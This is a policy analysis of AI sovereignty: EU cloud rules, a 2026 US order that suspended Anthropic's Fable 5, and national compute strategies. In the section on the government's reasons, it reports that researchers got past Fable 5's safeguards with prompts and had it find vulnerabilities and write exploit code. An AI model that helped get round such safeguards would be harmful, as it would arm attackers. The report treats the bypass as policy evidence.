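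The Commission replies that autonomy is the capacity to act alone where necessary while staying open to partners. It says this only of levels 1 to 3, so it seems to accept that level 4 is meant to be closed. Governments would reserve level 4 for the most critical work, such as defence, where isolation is often the aim. Open-source software offers a way to reach it without starting from scratch, since a European provider can keep and maintain its own copy. But a literal reading of the rule could exclude even Linux, the operating system on most cloud servers, because American companies employ many of the people who maintain it. Auditors would need guidance on whether being able to maintain a separate copy is enough.

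The complaint about supply is the easiest to test. If few European providers qualify, public bodies will get few bids and pay more, or keep their present supplier under an exemption. France's central buying agency, UGAP, bought €84 million of cloud services in 2025, up from €52 million a year earlier, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. European operators got 69% of the 2025 total, but spending on services with the SecNumCloud certificate rose only from €20 million to €22 million, so its share fell from about 38% to 26%. Either there were too few suitable certified services, or most buyers did not think they needed one, and the figures don't show which.

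Supporters expect guaranteed public demand to bring more suppliers into the market. The Commission also thinks regulated private companies will copy the public sector's requirements. In the meantime, a public body could buy an unrecognised service if no comparable recognised one existed, if a similar tender in the past year had failed, or if compliance cost disproportionately more.

These exemptions protect services from disruption but also weaken the incentive to switch. Warso and Irion (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the draft is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up a European alternative, and they criticise the public-order threshold in particular. The Commission has a legal reason for that threshold, since the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement lets governments restrict foreign bidders when this is necessary to protect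 public order. A broader rule would help European suppliers more but would be harder to defend against claims of discrimination.

### Chips and models at level 4

The annexes place hardware "outside of the scope" of the criteria. The chips must be in the EU but can come from anywhere, so an American export rule could cut off a level 4 service's supply of new ones. Public buyers could give extra credit for European hardware when they buy innovative services, but the Commission suggests capping all such European preferences at a combined 15 points out of 120.

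Level 4 may be stricter about chips than its drafters intended. Nvidia writes both the firmware for its chips and the drivers that let other programs use them. Drivers are clearly software, and firmware updates are on the list of audit evidence. If auditors applied the ban on foreign control to both, an AI service running on Nvidia's chips could not reach level 4, and Europe has no comparable supplier.

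Paying for access to an AI system that somebody else hosts counts as buying a cloud service, so the levels apply to the delivery of the answers. However, the explanatory text at the start of the draft excludes "the AI system itself and its underlying model". An auditor would therefore check who runs the servers, but not whether the developer could withdraw the model or reserve its next version for other customers.

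The Commission proposes to help Europeans build their own frontier AI. It would recognise projects that involve at least three member states, and the EU would at least match the computing time those states contribute, as far as its available capacity allows. The draft does not guarantee a specific amount of computing time.

If State N were an EU member, its data centre could reach level 1 with the foreign cloud company running it through a local subsidiary. It could reach level 2 only if the company proved that its head office could not interfere. If N Cloud hired its own engineers and licensed the control software, the data centre might reach level 3. Level 4 would require control software that no foreign company controls.

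At levels 3 and 4, a foreign developer could not serve the ministries itself unless its country had level 3 approval. Otherwise it would have to give its weights to N Cloud, and it might well refuse. If it did, a ministry that needed the strongest model would probably claim the exemption for services with no comparable alternative and use the developer's own service on the developer's terms.

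## Who controls access to frontier models

A ministry can get access to a capable AI model in five ways. It can open an account with the developer, rent the model from a cloud company in a nearby region, have the weights installed in its own building, download a model whose weights are public, or use one that its own country has trained.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who can close it | What still works afterwards |
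| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer or its home state | Nothing |
| Cloud company's regional service | The developer and the cloud company | Either company, or the home state of either | The cloud, with whatever other models it offers |
| Weights installed on the customer's premises | The customer, usually in locked form | The developer, if the licence needs renewing, or its home state | The installed version, for as long as the lock allows |
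| Open weights | Anyone who has downloaded them | Nobody, for a version already downloaded | Everything except future versions |
| Model trained at home | The country's own developer | The country's own government | Everything, though foreign chip makers can delay the next version |

The developer of a model still sets the terms of access when a customer uses it through a regional cloud service, even if the machines are in the customer's own country and the bill comes from Amazon or Microsoft. When AWS began offering Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days and allow human review of them. AWS warned that this data would leave AWS's security boundary. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that on Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic is the data processor and guarantees the service, although the model runs on Microsoft's machines.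 When Fable 5.1 arrived in September, AWS (2026) explained that Anthropic's access policies apply on every platform that offers the model. A new scheme will let eligible customers keep their data in a cloud environment they control, which helps with confidentiality but doesn't stop Anthropic from withdrawing the model.

Providers also withdraw models for ordinary commercial reasons. On 8 July 2026, Google gave about six weeks' notice that its cloud would stop serving xAI's Grok 4.1 models, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Fable 5 customers had far less warning in June.

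### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review, in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, under its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like attempts at hacking.

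At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial model already in wide public use.

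Anthropic's older models remained available, so most customers lost only its most capable models. They could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which Google's cloud had added just two weeks earlier. But the order made no exception for friendly governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and it lost access while still evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

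American organisations regained access first. In a second letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed unavailable to everyone until Anthropic restored it on 1 July, the day after the department lifted the order.

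*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions Lutnick attached to lifting the restrictions: Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious use. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

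### Why the government acted, and Anthropic's reply

The letter of 12 June gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts and have it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

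The administration feared that hostile users would do the same. It had some reason to worry about any bypass, since Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards added, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anyone who removed the safeguards completely would have had a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for the public.

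Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique fell far short of that. The company tested other models on the same material and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including its own small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because nobody knows how to make safeguards that never fail.

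Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back on sale, but anyone with access to the eight models could check the result. If it is right, shutting down Fable 5 while the others stayed on sale did little to hinder attackers. The government had not publicly explained its concern by late June. Its best defence is that officials had to decide quickly whether Mythos-level abilities were leaking out, but that justifies a brief emergency pause better than one lasting eighteen days. As a concession, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming questions than before.

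### The cut-off on other companies' clouds

Commerce wrote only to Anthropic, but the models also stopped on clouds that Anthropic doesn't own. The evidence is best for Amazon. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which AWS explains that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Amazon had launched Fable 5 on its Bedrock service in Virginia and Stockholm, so the order ended access to a model running in Sweden.

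GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, announced in a note dated 12 June that it had suspended Fable 5 in every version of its programming assistant, Copilot. Google's release notes record the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June but not its suspension. But Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it would re-enable the models on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry (Microsoft's service for running AI models) as quickly as possible, so all three must have stopped offering them. Neither Google nor Microsoft seems to have published a list of regions, but since Anthropic had disabled the models for all its customers, it is very unlikely that either company kept them available in any region.

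Cloud service resumed unevenly. On 1 July the Japanese firm Classmethod found Fable 5 listed in five Bedrock regions, including Ireland and Tokyo, but no longer in Stockholm. The firm's requests through the American regions worked, while those through Bedrock's worldwide route failed for reasons it couldn't determine (Classmethod, *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

For a customer in Sweden, choosing a European region made no difference. European politicians began to talk of an American "kill switch", and Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said the case showed the need for technological sovereignty, according to the think tank CEPA. The Commission had published its cloud proposal only nine days before the order. Even a service at the proposal's strictest level would have lost Fable 5, because the levels don't cover the model.

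### Can answering a question be an export?

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, American export controls also cover the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, known as a "deemed export". An engineer in Texas who shows restricted blueprints to a Canadian colleague may therefore need a licence. The June order extended this idea to hosted access. The department counted a Canadian's question to Fable 5 as an export, whether typed in Toronto or in Texas, although the weights never left Anthropic's servers.

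The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions, without a public rule or comment period. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

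Mayer Brown's lawyers find several problems with this. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's own export bureau said that using software over a network isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions are still on the bureau's website, and companies have relied on them for years. The bureau can change its mind, but a court would expect it to explain why.

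Another difficulty is the statute's definition of technology, which covers information necessary to develop, produce or use some product. The letter didn't identify a product for which the models were necessary. An earlier rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, would have controlled the weights of advanced models but not access to them. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, while the letter required a licence for every foreigner, including Britons and Canadians.

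The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending on 30 June, according to Mayer Brown. The bill may be a sign that the bureau lacked the power it used on 12 June, but legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already has. Washington's November rules on remote access to American chips raise a similar question about when using something from abroad counts as exporting it.

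The government could defend a narrower theory. If a model writes working attack code for a user in another country, the answer may be controlled technology, and sending it abroad would be an export in the traditional sense, like emailing a blueprint. Mayer Brown mentions this reading, in which the bureau was concerned about the models' offensive output. This theory would justify controls on some answers about hacking, but it would hardly justify stopping a Canadian from using Fable 5 to draft a contract.

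A company that did roughly that has sued the government. Legion LegalTech, of San Jose, California, makes drafting software for lawyers, and some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, arguing that the department exceeded its powers under the 2018 act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). Anthropic isn't a party to the case.

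The department lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which left the judge with no order to suspend. American courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute has ended, with an exception for government actions that are likely to recur but end too soon for a court to review. Lutnick's warning that he could reimpose the restrictions should help Legion argue for that exception. No court seems to have ruled on the department's theory by early December, so the department could still rely on it in another order.

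### Running the machines without securing the model

Suppose State N has now fixed everything in its data centre that it can fix. Its fund owns the machines, its own engineers run them, and no foreign company can switch off the control software. The ministries still use the foreign frontier model through hosted access. The case for thinking that they could lose it anyway is short:

1. State N runs its own compute.
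2. The model's weights stay with a foreign developer.
3. The developer obeys its home state.
4. So the home state can take the model away without touching State N's machines.

The conclusion follows from the first three statements, so anyone who rejects it must show that one of them is false or that State N can make one of them false.

Anthropic's response to the June order is good evidence that developers obey, because the company wasn't especially compliant. It was already suing the government because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Bove, citing Politico, adds that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. When the formal order came, Anthropic switched the models off the same evening while protesting that the order was wrong.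 HSF Kramer notes that it then negotiated rather than suing over the order.

Such an order also harms the home state, which may limit how often it issues one. In June the harm was large because American customers lost the models too, and this probably helped keep the order short. The harm may be smaller next time. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic has updated its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, it could cut off foreigners while still serving Americans, and far fewer voters and companies in the United States would have a reason to complain.

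Baker McKenzie advises companies to spread their work over several models. This is sensible protection against an order that names one developer. In June, for example, a ministry with an OpenAI account could have carried on with GPT-5.5. Using several models is less useful when the developers are based in the same country. That same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, its newest and best model, to vetted partners at the US government's request, while another leading American developer was holding back its best model under an order.

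State N still needs model weights. It can try to have them installed in its own data centre, use published weights, or train a model itself.

### Weights installed in State N

Some developers already let customers run closed models on their own premises. In 2025 Google made its Gemini models available on the disconnected version of its cloud. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada license their commercial models to run on customers' own servers. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, though this was a deal with its own government. Anthropic offered Fable 5 only as a service, on its own platforms and the big American clouds.

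Having a model's weights on site gives a state less control if the weights are locked. Google's system uses confidential computing, which here keeps the customer out as well. State N could query the model freely, but it couldn't read the weights and would have trouble moving them to machines that Google hadn't approved. What State N gains therefore depends mostly on the contract. If the model runs only while a subscription is current, the developer can end State N's access by not renewing it. State N should ask for a permanent licence to the installed version, and check that the system still works after being disconnected for longer than any renewal period.

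The home state has firmer legal ground here than it had in June, because sending a copy of the weights abroad is much easier to describe as an export than answering a question. It could refuse to license the delivery or any later version. Once a copy is in place and doesn't need renewing, the home state can forbid the developer to support it but can't easily stop the copy from running.

The strongest models may also be the hardest to get in this form, because of how developers keep them safe. Anthropic justified releasing Fable 5 by citing its classifiers, its monitoring and the 30 days of data that let it detect patterns of misuse. On a disconnected system in State N, Anthropic would see none of the traffic and couldn't quickly replace a classifier that someone had bypassed. It would be trusting State N's staff with something close to Mythos 5. A developer might accept that from a close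 ally's defence ministry, but probably not from a country it hardly knows.

### Open weights and the gap

If a model's weights are open, they do not stay with a foreign developer. State N's compute then becomes essential, because even though nobody can withdraw the model, State N cannot use it without hardware to run it.

A large model can run on just a few servers. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2025, has about a trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640, and two servers can hold the model with some room to spare. A cluster of 1,024 chips has 128 such servers and could run up to 64 copies at once, enough to serve many tax clerks.

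Access to an open-weight model can depend on who runs the copy. Google's cloud offers such models as a hosted service, and on 21 July 2026 it announced that it would retire 16 of them three months later, including versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. Customers who used the models only through Google had to move to another model or another host, while anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running them.

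Open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI measures the lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a score on a combined index of tests and an open-weight model matching it. It estimated a lag of about a year in late 2024 and an average of about three months in October 2025. In late 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind.

Such estimates probably make the open models look slightly closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can train for well-known tests, and the comparison leaves out the stronger models that companies reserve for selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. However, Kimi K2.7's success with the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report is a small sign that the gap can disappear on a particular task.

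Whether a few months' lag matters depends on the work. A tax office that summarises letters would hardly notice it, but a cybersecurity agency would, because attackers with the newest model could find flaws that the agency's own model missed. An open-weight model on their own machines is therefore a good backup for most of State N's ministries, and some could use it every day.

### China's draft export rules

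That reserve depends on companies continuing to publish weights, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and promises simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

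The draft wouldn't affect weights that State N has already downloaded, but access to future models is less certain. A developer that wanted to publish a restricted model might first need a licence, even if a simplified one, which would let officials in Beijing delay or refuse the release. If they held back only the strongest models, developers would still release open weights, but the gap would widen. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

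The draft also does not restrict hosted access, the kind that Washington cut off in June. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model in State N's data centre. The rules would therefore push State N towards hosted access, which is the easiest kind to cut off later.

State N can't rely on American companies to fill the gap. Meta became known in AI for its open-weight Llama models, but it offers its newer Muse Spark models as a hosted service. State N's cheapest precaution is to download each good open-weight model as it appears, since even a model with a trillion weights fits on an ordinary disk.

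### A model trained at home

A model that State N trained itself would have no foreign developer, so no home state other than its own could order anyone to withdraw it. The difficulty is the amount of computing. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision that developers commonly use in training, and a well-run cluster might sustain 40% of that. For 1,024 chips this gives

1,024 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10^17 calculations a second.

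Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. State N's cluster would need about 19 months to do the same. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, is about 5 × 10^26, which would take the cluster almost 40 years. Better algorithms now let developers reach GPT-4's level with much less computing, so 19 months is too pessimistic for a country that only wants a useful model. But frontier developers benefit from the same improvements and have far more chips.

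State N would also depend more on chip makers to train a model at home than to run one. When it runs a finished model, losing a few chips each month only slows the answers. To train a competitive successor, it would need thousands of new chips at a time, and the chip maker's home state could refuse to license them.

In September 2025 two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a publicly funded model with up to 70 billion weights. They trained it on more than a thousand languages, including Romansh, and published the weights and the training recipe. Apertus does not compete with the best closed models and was never meant to. But its engineers know how to prepare data, train a large model and correct its bad behaviour, and State N would need people with those skills to adapt another developer's open weights to its own languages and laws.

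## Four national compute strategies compared

No government supplies every layer of an AI data centre itself, and these four pay for different layers. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is investing in a very large campus that American companies will run. The European Union co-owns public supercomputers and plans to rent time on much larger private sites. India subsidises chips that its start-ups rent from local providers and backs companies that train models. Britain has a few public machines and relies on private investors, many of them foreign, for the rest.

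### The UAE: Emirati money and American operators

President Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would reach 5 gigawatts, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre, and the Emirati AI company G42 would lead a consortium with American partners. The same month, OpenAI announced that G42 would build the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it with Nvidia's chips. Of the four strategies, this one is closest to State N at the outset.

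The campus doesn't seem to be serving users yet. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is now commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Commissioning means testing the power, cooling and other systems before normal use.

In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The chips also need American export licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42, on condition that the company met security and reporting requirements. A rack of 72 GB300s draws about 140 kilowatts, so 35,000 of them need roughly 70 megawatts, a third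 of the first stage. Chips for the rest would need other licences. American operators can apply for their own, as Microsoft has done for its sites in the UAE.

It is unclear how much of the capacity the UAE can rely on for its own use. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the first gigawatt will be enough to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, but his statement is about size and does not promise any agency priority. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary deal would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies' data centres in the country.

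The two sides also own parts of each other's companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and took a board seat. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and funds in the region are reportedly discussing a further round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Owning shares in OpenAI might at least get the company to listen to the UAE.

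The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has also shown that data centres in the region are vulnerable to attack. Iranian attacks in March damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and AWS's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources say officials now expect to spread the project's later stages over several sites, put some of them underground and add air defences. G42 says work is progressing as planned. A country usually wants compute at home so that it can keep working in a crisis, but in this crisis the data centres were themselves attacked, partly because an American company owned them.

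### The EU: public supercomputers now, gigafactories later

The EU's existing supercomputers belong to the EuroHPC programme. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU), which pools EU and national money, counts twelve machines, including Alice Recoque in France, which won't arrive until 2027. The most powerful is JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, which ranks fifth in the world on the TOP500 list, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The JU and Germany paid for JUPITER and share its time, and Jülich's staff run it. Its Nvidia AI chips are equivalent to about 24,000 H100s.

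Researchers use these machines for science and for training open models. The Latvian company Tilde, for example, trained its 30-billion-parameter TildeOpen model on LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland. The programme also supports 19 "AI factories", which help small companies and start-ups use the supercomputers free of charge.

AI gigafactories are a much larger plan and work in a different way. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC opened a competition for up to seven of them, which Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, describes as sites of at least 100,000 chips each. The official terms, in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), are more modest:

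- Four medium sites need 25,000 H100-equivalents at first and 75,000 later.
- Three large sites need 40,000 at first and 100,000 later.

A medium site would therefore open at about the size of JUPITER. The EU has set aside €1 billion for the first phase (4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million). The second phase could add up to €4 billion, but only if the next EU budget funds it. Member states must at least match both sums, which gives the headline figure of €10 billion in public money.

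The EU and its member states will pay for computing time at the AI gigafactories over five years, and the winning consortia will pay for construction and running costs. The public will not own the machines, so it will have no chips when the payments end. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes this as guaranteed demand and notes that EU law also allowed more direct support. The EU's payments can't exceed 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. If the EU pays the maximum and member states match it, public money will cover about a third of the equipment cost, and probably less than a third of the total cost once buildings and electricity are included.

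Buying compute time has an advantage too, because the private owners bear the loss if the chips go out of date. But the terms on priority are weak. If a public body needs a large undivided block of chips, say to train a model, the consortium only has to try to provide it "on a best-efforts basis".

The terms on control are stronger. Every bidder must appoint a coordinator that Europeans effectively control, under much the same definition of control as in the Commission's cloud proposal. The company that hosts the site must be established in the EU, and its staff or the coordinator's must do the critical work there. Within four years of opening, each site should have a European-controlled software stack. However, only the coordinator, the host, the location and the number of chips are conditions for entry. Evaluators will score the plans for operations and software, so a weak plan probably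 lowers a bid's score rather than disqualifying it.

The sovereignty conditions also have a large exception. Big "anchor customers", including American cloud companies, may rent part of a gigafactory and run it on their own terms, outside most of the conditions, though the screening of users still applies to them. The exception helps a consortium fill a very expensive building, but an American company could end up operating part of a site that the EU calls sovereign.

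Bidding has been slow. The first deadline was 12 November, but Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that Brussels had moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of early bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit on the last day. Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026) reports that Nokia, Telia and three other firms have announced a bid. In November EuroHPC moved the deadline for the medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, to give member states time to approve their budgets (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Winners have up to 18 months after signing to open their sites, so the first gigafactories will probably start operating in the second half of 2028.

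### India: renting chips by the hour

India's government has mostly subsidised the rental of private companies' chips instead of building its own data centres. The companies offer the chips through a government portal under the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (a little over a billion US dollars). Start-ups, researchers and public agencies can rent more than 38,000 chips at about 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) an hour each, which Business Standard calls far below international rates. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* places the data centres in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar.

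Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the 14 winning bidders use chips from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, AWS and Google. Amazon and Google have mostly rented out their chips through their own clouds, so some of this Indian capacity is probably in American companies' data centres. The providers may also sell time to foreign customers. The subsidy therefore gives Indian users a low price but doesn't reserve the chips for them.

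The headline number is also a poor guide to use. By July 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million chip-hours, as the news agency ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). If all 38,000 chips ran without a break, they would deliver that in

9,318,000 ÷ 38,000 ≈ 245 hours, or about ten days.

The total probably leaves out the largest grants. In 2025 the mission gave the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months to train models, or about 18 million chip-hours if Sarvam had all the chips for the whole period. Even with several grants of that size, approved use would be small compared with the roughly 330 million chip-hours that 38,000 chips can supply in a year. The unofficial tracker veda.ng also shows a gap between chips committed and chips in use, citing a letter from the mission to providers that the Economic Times reported.

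The mission's support for models has produced more results. It has chosen 20 proposals, including those for Sarvam's models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights, a speech model from Gnani and multilingual models from BharatGen. The mission claims that some of these beat frontier models on tests in Indian languages, mainly at understanding documents. The claim is plausible, since foreign developers have less reason to work on those languages, but such results aren't evidence about general ability.

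The government is also set to acquire 1% to 2% of Sarvam in exchange for subsidised compute (Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*), a stake too small to block any company decision by itself.

In November 2026 Sarvam announced a service for running open-weight models, some of them Chinese. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that a publicly supported company should answer for this choice, but they blame a policy that picks a few champions and neglects the industry around them. Sarvam's choice is sensible for continuity, because no foreign developer can shut down such a service.

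### Britain: public machines beside private sites

The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, the main machine in Britain's AI Research Resource. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplied the system, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. The University of Cambridge runs the smaller Dawn, which has 1,024 Intel chips. The government will have spent about £350 million on the two by 2030, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

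The science ministry decides who gets time on Isambard-AI, and researchers pay nothing (ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI*). Companies backed by the Sovereign AI Unit get dedicated access (the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*). The AI Security Institute uses the machine to study the risks of advanced models. A team from University College London, Bangor University and Nvidia used it to train one of Nvidia's open-weight models to reason in Welsh. All of this capacity therefore serves national purposes, which is not true of the largest project in any of the other three strategies.

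The UK's AI Research Resource is small, though. In August 2026 the government added AMD to the list of partners in *AI Research Resource* (2026). It also plans the twentyfold expansion that Clifford recommended, according to Computer Weekly. That would be roughly 110,000 to 130,000 chips like the current ones, comparable to a large European gigafactory.

Private companies plan to build far more. In September 2025 Microsoft and the British company Nscale announced a site at Loughton, near London, with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *Amazon Leads Bids for Teesside Site* reports that Amazon is the favourite, ahead of Google and OpenAI, to develop a former steelworks in north-east England where 1.4 gigawatts of power could be available in 2029. Nobody has yet decided to build there. Both sites fall in the domestic part of Clifford's scheme.

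### The four side by side

The table reflects the US chip export rules in force at the end of 2025. American companies then needed a licence to ship their most advanced chips to the UAE, but generally not to EU countries, India or Britain. This difference could change if the rules do. The January 2025 rule that the Trump administration dropped would have capped exports to India and several EU members, including Poland.

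| | UAE | EU | India | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running in December 2026 | Nothing on the campus; first 200 MW in commissioning | JUPITER (about 24,000 H100-equivalents) and smaller machines | More than 38,000 chips on offer | Isambard-AI (5,448 chips) and Dawn (1,024) |
| Announced | 1 GW, then 5 GW | Up to seven gigafactories | A public system of 1.1 exaflops, on order | Twentyfold public expansion; private sites at Loughton and perhaps Teesside |
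| Site | Abu Dhabi, later stages perhaps elsewhere | Member states | Six or more Indian cities | Bristol and Cambridge |
| Owner | G42 and partners | Public bodies now; private consortia for gigafactories | Private providers, mostly Indian | Publicly funded universities; private owners elsewhere |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle, as planned | Public research centres; consortia under a European-controlled coordinator | The providers | The universities; private companies elsewhere |
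| Chip supplier | Nvidia | Mainly Nvidia and AMD | Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon, Google | Nvidia and Intel |
| American chip licence | Needed, with security and reporting terms | Generally not needed | Generally not needed | Generally not needed |
| Capacity for national use | No published share for the government | All of the supercomputers; a bought share of gigafactories | Low prices for approved users | All of the public machines; none known at private sites |
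| Models | OpenAI's, as planned; Emirati open-weight models elsewhere | Research and open-weight models | Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and others | Research and open-weight models |

Every chip supplier in the table is American. India's government says on its Digital India site that GPUs come mainly from one country, presumably Taiwan. Alongside the gigafactory call, the European Commission signed supply letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories*. The letters may help in a shortage, but the companies would still have to obey an export ban.

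### If a supplier withdrew

Under the withdrawal test, a departing operator would hurt the UAE most. If OpenAI and Oracle left Stargate UAE, G42 would still have the buildings, the power and whatever chips it owned. It already runs a cloud business, so its engineers could probably restart the machines within weeks. But it would have to follow the terms of its American licences, and it would get no more chips if American officials doubted that it was doing so.

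JUPITER, Isambard-AI and Dawn do not depend on a foreign operator. In India, a user whose provider failed could move to another, although a model halfway through training on 4,000 chips would be hard to move. If the operator left a private site in Britain, or any part of a gigafactory rented by an American cloud company, customers would lose their service and the government would have no logins to restore it.

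If Nvidia withdrew, none of the four would lose its existing compute immediately. At the 5% annual failure rate assumed for State N, Isambard-AI would have about 5,180 working chips after one year and 4,670 after three. The planned expansions would suffer much sooner, since the gigafactories, the Emirati campus and Britain's twentyfold increase all need chips that have not been delivered. India's five suppliers give it some protection against a shortage at one company, but none against the US government, which could stop all five at once.

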